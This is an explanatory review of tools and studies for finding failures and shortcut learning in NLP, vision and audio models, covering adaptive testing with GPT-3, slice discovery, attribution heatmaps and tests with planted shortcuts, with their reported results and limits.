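*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a tool in which the language model GPT-3 writes tests and a person judges them. A language model can write hundreds of tests quickly, but many of them are invalid. A person writes tests slowly but can see at a glance whether one is valid.

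Each test has an input, an expectation and a failure score, which is higher the closer the model comes to failing or the more clearly it fails. If the expectation is "not negative", for example, the score can be the probability that the model assigns to "negative". Related tests go into a topic, which works like a folder and can contain subtopics. The Testing Loop then runs as follows:

1. The user opens a topic that holds a few seed tests. The model may pass all of them.
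2. The tool picks seven tests from the topic, favouring those with high failure scores, and joins them into a prompt.
3. GPT-3 continues the list. The tool usually collects between 25 and 150 separate continuations, each of which is a proposed test.
4. The tool runs every proposal through the model under test and sorts the proposals by failure score, highest first.
5. The user reads the top few, ignores the invalid ones and files the valid ones in the topic or in a new subtopic.
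6. The tool builds the next prompt from the enlarged topic, and the loop repeats.

In Ribeiro and Lundberg's example, the seed tests were statements such as "I am an Asian man", which a sentiment model shouldn't call negative. Microsoft's service passed these tests. The first round of proposals included "I am a racial minority", which the service called negative. The user ignored another proposal, "I am tired of being silenced", because it is negative. The user filed the valid proposals under "Racial" and "Immigration", then opened "Immigration" and asked for more. The tests there had been borderline, but the new proposals included clear failures such as "I am an undocumented new hire".

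The choice of tests for the prompt moves the search towards failures. GPT-3 writes sentences similar to those in its prompt, so a prompt full of tests that the tested model nearly fails tends to produce more such tests, and the model fails some of the new ones outright. One user accepted a series of proposed sentences, all negative. The tested model's confidence that the sentence was positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for a complaint about pizza, 0.60 for one about Thai escargot and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

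A search like this can get stuck on one kind of sentence. To prevent that, the tool adds random noise to the failure scores, skips each test with a probability of 25% and penalises any test that closely resembles one already in the prompt. It also penalises tests that the user has moved to a subtopic, since the user has already explored those. The tool puts the highest-scoring test last, because language models give more weight to the end of a prompt. If all seven tests have the same expectation, the tool leaves it out and gives GPT-3 only a list of sentences.

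### How much AdaTest helped testers

In the first user study, ten people with a background in machine learning tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older language model that they used to complete sentences. They had eight minutes for each combination of model, topic and tool, and always started from four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A participant found fewer with AdaTest only once, by a single test. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers built a matching interface for CheckList that showed the model's scores immediately, randomised the order of the tools, and removed invalid tests and near-duplicates from the counts.

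The failures also show what templates can miss. The CheckList suite had covered the same topics on the same Microsoft model and found failure rates of 4% and 0%. But the model classified "I really liked this place" correctly and labelled "I really like this place" neutral. It also labelled "I will not be coming back" negative, but switched to positive when the sentence went on to mention finding a better place. Templates can miss such failures because few testers would think to try both versions of these sentences.

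The second study involved 24 people in the United States with no background in programming or data science, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for harmless political comments that a content moderation service would label toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes with a faster version of Dynabench's interface and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

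Participants always used AdaTest second, after they had some practice with the model. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that this practice could account for a factor of at most 2.5, based on how much people improved between their first and second topics without AdaTest. That would still leave AdaTest with about a fourfold advantage.

The participants wrote some tests from their own political viewpoint and others as if they held the opposite one. Six other people judged whether they might post the comments themselves. Comments written from the writer's own viewpoint passed this check twice as often, so a tester who imagines how another group writes may report failures that group would never encounter.

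One case study shows what AdaTest's loop adds to the language model. A company team was building a model to spot tasks in emails and had already used both CheckList and GPT-3 to find and fix bugs. Two team members then spent an hour with AdaTest, which used the same GPT-3, and found many new bugs. They also found that their model still labeled some sentences about waiting as tasks, a fault they thought they had fixed.

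Failures per minute measure how productive a tester is, not how often the model fails. The tool searches for failures and then for more near them, so the finished topics contain far more failures than ordinary text does. Topics found on one model are useful starting points for another but need some adapting. Most topics built on Microsoft's service immediately produced failures on Google's. The immigration topic produced none until one more round of proposals turned up "I am an immigrant myself".

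### Searching for photographs with AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to image models. Its tool, AdaVision, retrieves existing images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web, instead of writing new tests. It searches the collection using CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained to give an image and a fitting description similar embeddings, so the images nearest to the embedding of "stop sign" mostly show stop signs.

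Gao and colleagues also gave a formal definition of a bug. A topic *t*, such as "stop sign in snow", is a bug if

E<sub>*x*∼P(X|*t*)</sub>[test on *x* fails] ≫ E<sub>*x*∼P(X)</sub>[test on *x* fails]

The left side is the failure rate on images drawn at random from the topic, and the right side is the failure rate on images in general. The sign ≫ means "much greater than", with no exact margin. The definition uses the rate over the whole topic, so ten failures are not enough if the user had to look through a thousand images of the topic to find them.

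The search starts with the images nearest to the topic's name. The user marks a few as passed, failed or off-topic. AdaVision then picks up to three of the marked images that belong to the topic, with probabilities proportional to

1 − *y* × *s*

where *y* is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and *s* is the model's confidence in its answer. An image that the model got wrong with confidence 0.9 has a weight of 1.9, and one that it got right with the same confidence has a weight of 0.1, so the failure is 19 times as likely to be picked. The tool averages the embeddings of the chosen images, using random weights, to get a point *q*<sub>image</sub>. It then moves part of the way from there towards the embedding of the topic's name, *q*<sub>text</sub>:

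*q* = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] *q*<sub>image</sub> + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] *q*<sub>text</sub>

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the search uses only the topic's name, and at λ = 0 it uses only the chosen images. In between, it finds images that fit the topic's name and resemble earlier failures. The next batch is the images nearest to *q*, excluding near-copies of images the user has already marked. After each round, two small classifiers learn from the user's marks and rank likely failures first.

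When a topic is exhausted, the tool prompts GPT-3 for new ones, such as unusual varieties of an object or conditions that would make the object hard to see. The prompt includes earlier topics with high failure rates.

Forty people with training in machine learning tried the tool on an image classifier, an object detector or a captioning model. Each did one round with the full tool and one with a limited version that searched only by the topic's name. The order was random, and the two rounds used different objects. Participants found close to twice as many failures with the full tool. Gao and colleagues credited a participant with a bug after eight or ten failures in one topic, depending on the task. By that count, 28 participants found at least one bug with the full tool and 16 did with the limited version. Twelve found two or more with the full tool, compared with one person using the limited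 version.

The simpler version also lacked the suggested topics and the automatic sorting, so the study doesn't show how much the image search alone contributed. A smaller experiment isolated the image search. For 12 broad topics, one of the researchers marked the first 100 images from each kind of search, and searching near earlier failures found significantly more failures than searching by name.

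Several of the bugs look like shortcuts. The classifier, ViT-H/14, often labeled pictures of kitchen counters "microwave" when there was no microwave in them, and labeled pictures with witch hats "cauldron". Other bugs were errors on hard pictures, such as stop signs partly covered by snow.

### Grouping errors automatically

Slice discovery is meant to automate the search for failures. A slice is a subset of the data with something in common. A slice-discovery program takes a trained model and a labelled dataset, and returns slices on which the model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used program that works in three steps.

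Domino first computes an embedding of every image with CLIP or a similar model. It then groups the images into clusters that are alike in content and also in the kind of mistake the model makes on them. To do so, it fits a mixture model, a statistical model in which each image belongs to one of several hidden slices. For an image with embedding *z*, true label *y* and predicted label *ŷ*, the fit for slice *j* is

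P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)<sup>γ</sup> × P(*ŷ* | *j*)<sup>γ</sup>

Domino adds these values over all slices, takes the logarithm, sums over all images and adjusts the slices to make the total as large as possible. γ controls how much the labels matter relative to the content. Suppose the model predicts "waterbird" for an image that fits two slices equally well, except that this prediction is twice as common in one of them. Domino favours that slice 2 to 1 with γ = 1, and 2<sup>10</sup> to 1, or 1,024 to 1, with γ = 10. A high γ therefore separates mistakes from correct answers, but it can also group unrelated images because the model made the same mistake on them.

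In its last step, Domino writes a caption for each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For a slice of landbirds on water, the subtraction should remove most of the landbird information and leave something close to the embedding of "water".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known slice of the data on which the model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, its top-ranked caption described the slice correctly about a third of the time or slightly more.

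The result is less encouraging for shortcuts. On known slices of photographs that came from a correlation between the label and another property, Domino's clustering did worse than sorting the pictures by true and predicted label. Sorting probably works because a single shortcut causes mostly one type of mistake, such as classifying landbirds as waterbirds.

### Do the slices predict new failures?

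If a description captures a real bug, the model should fail often on new images that match it. Gao and colleagues used this test to compare AdaVision with two versions of Domino on six kinds of object, including bananas, brooms and candles. One version wrote captions by filling in templates with BERT, and the other used the captioning model OFA. Each method supplied 30 topics. For each usable topic, the researchers retrieved images from LAION-5B, left out any that AdaVision's users had already seen, and checked the first 50 that fitted the description.

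| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with OFA captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Domino with BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's topics had more than three times the failure rate of Domino's on ViT-H/14. They also had a higher failure rate than Domino's on ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, even though AdaVision's users had searched for failures only in ViT-H/14 and Domino had analysed each network separately.

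The rates exclude captions that made no sense or didn't mention the object, which favors Domino. These made up 61.6% of the BERT captions, among them "a photo of skiing at sandal", and 33.3% of the OFA captions.

In other respects the comparison favours AdaVision. Its users had searched LAION-5B, the same collection that supplied the new images, while Domino had only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class. If a model is 90% accurate on a class, Domino has only about five errors to cluster. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six objects.

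Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines. That is somewhat harsh for ViT-H/14, where Domino's usable captions led to failure rates five to six times that of a generic description. They also compare Domino with the 11.5% failure rate on ImageNet itself, but that figure includes answers that name a different object that is also in the picture, which the rates in the table exclude.

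In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had people describe the slices instead. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs on which an object detector had done badly. The groups came from Domino, a similar program called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the detector's errors. The students described the kind of picture they thought the detector had trouble with. The researchers then collected other pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on pictures of the object in general.

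By this measure, 73% of the descriptions from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino did much better here than in the comparison with AdaVision, probably in part because people wrote the descriptions and because the detector was a small network with many errors to cluster.

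The study also found that a slice whose pictures clearly share a theme does not necessarily point to a real weakness, contrary to a common assumption. The number of pictures that matched a student's description was almost uncorrelated with whether the description was correct (0.06). Even when at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for all slices from the two programs.

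This can happen because the programs look for errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of trains, whether or not there is snow, and the data include 200 pictures of trains in snow. A program could group the 20 snowy pictures with missed trains into one slice. Anyone who looked at it would wrongly conclude that snow is the problem. The slice is consistent and every error in it is real, but it leaves out the 180 snowy pictures that the detector got right.

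People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice. They all gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues recommend that users check any description on new data before acting on it, and suggest tools that would show counterexamples.

### Newer slice-discovery methods

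Methods from 2025 and 2026 respond to several of these problems. *HiBug2* (2025) reverses Domino's order by first generating descriptive tags for the images and then searching for combinations of tags on which the model does badly, so every slice has a readable description from the start. The drawback is the number of combinations. In a later comparison on object detection, HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, of which 36% were relevant to a known weakness.

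That comparison comes from *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which starts from hypotheses written as whole sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some from general knowledge and others from captions of the dataset. A second model, which handles both images and text, then rates from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each hypothesis. The program keeps a hypothesis only if the detector's error rate rises as the fit improves. It uses correct detections as well as errors, which addresses the problem in the train example. It rejected the hypothesis that the detector had trouble with very distant cars, because the errors followed no consistent trend.

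GH-ESD returned 102 slices, of which 74% were relevant. Together, the slices covered 90% of the known weaknesses, against 71% for HiBug2. Of the ten best-fitting objects in each slice, 73% belonged to the right weakness, against 63% for HiBug2. The trend test contributed little, since replacing it with a simple cut-off on the error rate lowered the combined score for precision and coverage by only 3.7% on average.

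These scores may not reveal much about how well the method finds unexpected shortcuts. Three experts wrote the list of known weaknesses after studying the errors of several models, and the researchers then replaced all other errors in the benchmark with correct answers, so a method gets no credit for finding something the experts missed. Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge alone reached 62% on the top-ten measure, while those drawn from the data reached 21%. Most of the method's success therefore comes from difficulties that someone could have listed without looking at the data, which is roughly what CheckList's list of capabilities provides for text.

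Older benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate the methods. On Waterbirds, Domino and GH-ESD both score 100% on the top-ten measure. *UNBOX* (2026), which needs only a model's output probabilities, reports 88.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after a repair based on the slices it found. Repairs based on Domino's slices reached 89.8% in the GH-ESD experiments, but the repair procedures differed, so the small difference means little.

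*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) brought people back into the process by having a program choose errors and an annotator judge whether they belonged to the same slice, meaning a group of errors that share a pattern. The best strategies chose the errors for which the program's predictions were least certain. On several slices of a toxic-comment detection task, these strategies reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available slice labels. People had defined the slices beforehand, so the experiment tests how few labels a program needs to fill in a known slice more than whether it can find a new one.

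### What a failing topic leaves open

A high failure rate on a topic shows where a model goes wrong but not which feature misleads it. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common reasons a model does badly on a slice of data. Such inputs may have been rare in training, many of their training labels may have been wrong, or the model may rely on a property that usually goes with the label but is misleading in this slice. Only the third is a shortcut, but all three can produce the same failure rate.

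*CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to narrow down the cause of failures with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a wing, and then predicts the label from them. The method separates slices where the network predicted a concept wrongly from slices where it predicted the concepts correctly but their combination was rare. Developers have to train such a network first, so they can't use the method directly on an ordinary classifier. They also still have to find out why the network got a concept wrong, since it may have used a shortcut to predict that concept.

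Captions can also name the wrong property. One Domino caption described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. Something else in the original images may have caused the errors, or the errors may have been a coincidence.

Searching for failures also misses a shortcut that gives the right answer on every input the tester can find, so the choice of data matters. LAION-5B contains many everyday scenes, but Gao and colleagues warn that it may not suit specialised fields such as medical or satellite imagery.

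Tests that change one thing at a time make it easier to identify the cause of a failure. When CheckList's testers replaced only the name of a place and the model's predicted sentiment changed, they knew which words had made the difference. The cause is harder to identify in AdaVision's kitchen pictures, because the photographs that the model labeled "microwave" may also have had cupboards, tiles and similar lighting.

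## Using heatmaps to find shortcuts

A heatmap is a picture of how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output, calculated by an attribution method. It can help to show which part of an input misled the model, such as the counters or the cupboards in AdaVision's kitchen photographs. Unlike a search for failures, it also works on inputs that the model gets right.

### How attribution methods assign credit

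Many attribution methods start from the gradient of the output *F* with respect to the input, which shows how a slight change in each part of the input, such as one pixel, would alter *F*. Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the feature's value:

credit of feature *i* = *x*<sub>i</sub> × ∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>

In a linear model, the slope is simply the feature's coefficient. The small bird network described earlier has the score *s* + 3*g*, where the shape *s* and the background *g* are each +1 or −1. The slopes are 1 and 3, which gives these credits:

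| Picture | Credit to shape | Credit to background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × (−1) = −3 | −2 (wrong) |

The network gets the first picture right, but the heatmap assigns three quarters of the credit for that answer to the background. A tester could therefore suspect the shortcut without seeing the network make a mistake.

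The gradient is less reliable when the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example *F*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so the feature gets no credit, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if *x* were 0. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

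credit of feature *i* = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. The credits always add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

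For the bird network and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives the same credits as the table, because the slopes never change. But the credits depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a waterbird on water, the waterbird on land gets a credit of 0 for its shape, because the shape is the same in both pictures, and −6 for its background.

Methods can also give different results with the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while a method based on Shapley values gives half to each, because it averages over the orders in which the features could change. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

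Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the model's output. It divides each neuron's share of the output score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. Other methods don't need access to the model's internals. LIME, for example, alters the input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model to the results.

### From many heatmaps to one candidate

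In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used relevance propagation on two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs. For some horse pictures, a neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the heatmap of an older classifier based on Fisher vectors highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier became much less confident that the picture showed a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

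Someone who looks at heatmaps one at a time can easily miss a cue like this. If a fifth of the pictures contain it, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance of including none. If 1% contain it, a sample of 100 still has a 37% chance of including none. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes that sensible-looking heatmaps don't show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut, because not every input contains the cue.

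Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, is Lapuschkin and colleagues' way to examine a whole dataset. It has four steps:

1. Calculate a heatmap for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size.
3. Connect each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, with stronger links between closer matches, and divide the resulting graph into clusters with few links between them.
4. Use the graph's eigenvalues, numbers calculated from its links, to judge how many clusters there are, and show the clusters to a person.

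The last step works because, when a graph has four unconnected pieces, the matrix that this kind of clustering normally uses has exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. If the pieces are only weakly connected, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A large gap between neighbouring eigenvalues therefore suggests that the model uses distinct strategies.

SpRAy found four clusters for the horse pictures. In one, the classifier had used the horse and rider, and in another, the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two showed the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The tag probably produced two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, so the same cue in a different place looks like a different strategy. A person has to recognise that both clusters show the same shortcut.

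SpRAy also found a shortcut that people had missed. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes and found nothing wrong with the neural network, but the clusters for "aeroplane" then revealed that the network was using the borders of the pictures. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. This is good evidence that clustering can expose an unsuspected shortcut, though it doesn't show how many others the method misses.

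### Tests with planted bugs

To measure how well heatmaps work, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut by putting every bird in their training pictures against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

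One study compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that gave all the credit to the background, which had been planted as a shortcut. Similarity was measured with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. A more lenient ideal weighted the background by each method's own heatmap of the empty scene, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. These lenient scores may be too high, since the method that reached 0.98 was one of the two that had scored below 0.08. Still, most of the methods highlighted the planted background.

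Heatmaps did not clearly reveal wrong labels in a test by Adebayo and colleagues. They switched the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared each mislabelled picture's heatmap with its heatmap from a model trained on the right label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a person would have had trouble telling the two heatmaps apart.

In another test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. Some methods produced nearly the same heatmaps even after the upper layers were randomized. One was guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. This is a serious weakness for finding shortcuts, because a heatmap that doesn't depend on the upper layers can highlight a tag just for standing out visually.

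The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These were the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
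| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the picture with random noise added. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for the sound model and the one that relied on the background. For every method, most participants said the heatmaps for the shortcut model did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended that model. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, which isn't possible when a shortcut leads to right answers.

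### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

The sky and bamboo experiment was a favourable case for heatmaps, because every training picture contained the shortcut. A tester who doesn't suspect a shortcut may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

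They first checked that each model relied on its planted cue by calculating what they call the spurious score. For a cue that goes with class *j*, this is

P(answer is *j* with the cue | answer is not *j* without it)

They counted a model as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then compared the heatmaps from four methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. For bone age, the average similarities were:

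| Method | Model uses the tag | Model ignores the tag | Model uses the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

As a rule of thumb, the paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. When the tag was in the picture, the heatmaps highlighted it, even for models that ignored it. Guided backpropagation was the best method in the first column and the worst in the second. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps matched the tag better for models that ignored it (0.76) than for models that used it (0.71). A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, unless the tester also knows what a normal model's heatmap looks like.

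None of the methods highlighted the blur well. The exact figures are uncertain because an appendix table lists similarities from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, but the paper's text is consistent with the lower figures.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of normal and shortcut-using models on pictures without the shortcut cue, to imitate a tester who doesn't suspect it. High similarity would mean that the shortcut-using model's heatmaps look normal. For the bone-age models with the tag, guided backpropagation scored 0.75, and the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39. They concluded that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. The scores don't fully support this on their own, because 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak similarity by their own rule, so those maps did differ. However, a tester usually has just one model, with no second set of heatmaps to compare. Even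 with two models, a difference on pictures without the tag wouldn't point to the tag as the cause, since two normal models trained with different random seeds might also produce different maps.

A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, tested this more directly. Only some participants learned that the dog classifier might rely on certain cues. Participants again rated it from 1 to 5. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the shortcut-using model a median of 3, whether or not they knew about the cues. Those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The heatmaps seem to have made people somewhat warier, but not enough to reject the model, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

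Only one group clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Its members knew about the possible cues and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. TCAV also works only if the user already suspects the cue, because someone has to think to collect pictures of hospital tags.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. The two positions are partly compatible, since an explanation can contain information about a shortcut without people noticing it.

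### Why credit is not the same as reliance

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

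The theorem concerns a user who wants to know whether changing a feature near its present value would change the output, and who has only the feature's credit to go on. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability that the user correctly says "yes" for any model that does respond, and specificity the lowest probability of correctly saying "no" for any model that doesn't. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

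Someone who ignores the credit and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the credit guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same credit. With a single feature, completeness makes the credit equal to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), so it depends only on the outputs at the input and the baseline. The function that levels off after *x* = 1 gets a credit of 1 at *x* = 2, even though small changes there don't change its output. Another function could rise steeply at *x* = 2 but have the same value there as at the baseline, and its credit would be 0.

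The theorem covers every model that a reasonably flexible network could represent, but attribution methods might work better on the models that training produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at detecting which features affected the output. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

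The image test is harder than most searches for shortcuts because it changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range, whereas removing a hospital tag changes many pixels by a lot. The results are therefore compatible with the experiments in which heatmaps highlighted a planted background. But they do mean that a feature's credit, whether high or zero, doesn't prove whether changing the feature would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing this directly by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs.

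### Describing explanations automatically

Recent methods try to reduce how much a person has to notice. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) turns explanations of sound classifiers into short lists of words. The program divides a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silences different combinations of them and estimates how much each piece affects the classifier's answer. It keeps the most important 10% and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound in captions. For each of these models, a language model reads the captions of 30 recordings from a class and lists five recurring concepts. The program reports a concept only if it appears in the lists for at least three of the six models.

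The researchers tested this on five classes of sound, each paired with a companion sound that often occurs with it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings with the companion and one on recordings without it. They then tested the first classifier on recordings without the companion to find out which companions had become shortcuts. They scored it by averaging its accuracy on the target class and its accuracy on all other classes.

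| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without | Companion-related concept reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four drops were statistically significant, so those classifiers had learned the shortcut. The program named three of the four companions and described the wind only as a "Continuous Sound". One of the six captioning models identified all four, so the rule requiring agreement seems to have removed a correct answer.

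The program raised no false alarms for the planted shortcuts. It didn't list a clock for the dog classifier, or any of the companion sounds for the five classifiers trained without them. Those five are a weak test, because their recordings had no companion sounds to caption. The dog classifier is a better test, because its recordings did contain clocks, but it is only one case. A caption of laughter may partly reflect how often laughter occurs near applause, whether or not the classifier uses the laughter.

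For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the program also reported concepts that the researchers had not planted, including "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". They attribute "Explosion" to captioning models misidentifying applause, and "Beep" to music that the program had cut off abruptly. They suggest that such concepts can also reveal unexpected shortcuts, since 21 of the 30 applause recordings had labels related to crowds. A tester would still need to remove the crowd noise to learn whether the classifier relies on it.

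### Separating shortcuts by location

One dataset can contain several shortcuts in different places, and averaging all the heatmaps would blur them together. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares three models to separate the shortcuts. The first is the model under test. The second is a reference model, trained on the same task but with the suspected cue roughly balanced across the labels. The third is trained to predict the cue itself, such as the background in Waterbirds.

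For each picture, the method divides the three heatmaps into the same grid and ranks the cells by importance. It removes whatever the reference model's ranking can explain from the other two rankings, then correlates what is left. A positive correlation suggests that the tested model uses the area where the cue is, beyond what the task requires. Each cell's contribution to the correlation gives a map of the possible shortcut, and a similar comparison gives a map of the regions that the task needs. The older version, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), combined these rankings across the whole dataset. The new version sorts the pictures into groups with similar maps, usually eight groups.

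Achara and colleagues applied it to five datasets in which they had created strong correlations. In one set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. The shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. The researchers also used each group's error rate to choose the riskiest 20% of new pictures, which contained well over 20% of the errors.

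In one experiment, an eighth of each picture was covered to check whether the heatmaps marked regions that mattered. On Waterbirds, a vision transformer (a common type of image network) was 81.4% accurate with nothing covered. Covering the main task regions lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for random regions, so the task maps had clearly marked regions that mattered. Covering the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

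The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. Covering the shortcut widened the 41.6-point gap between the best and worst groups of pictures by 0.9 points, when it should have narrowed it. One likely reason is that the background fills most of the picture, so enough of it was still visible to the network. In the chest X-rays, where the cue was easier to locate, covering the group's shortcut regions narrowed the gap by 7.3 points. In microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, it widened the gap by 7.9 points. Staining, scanner and colour differences affect the whole image, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be hard to isolate by location.

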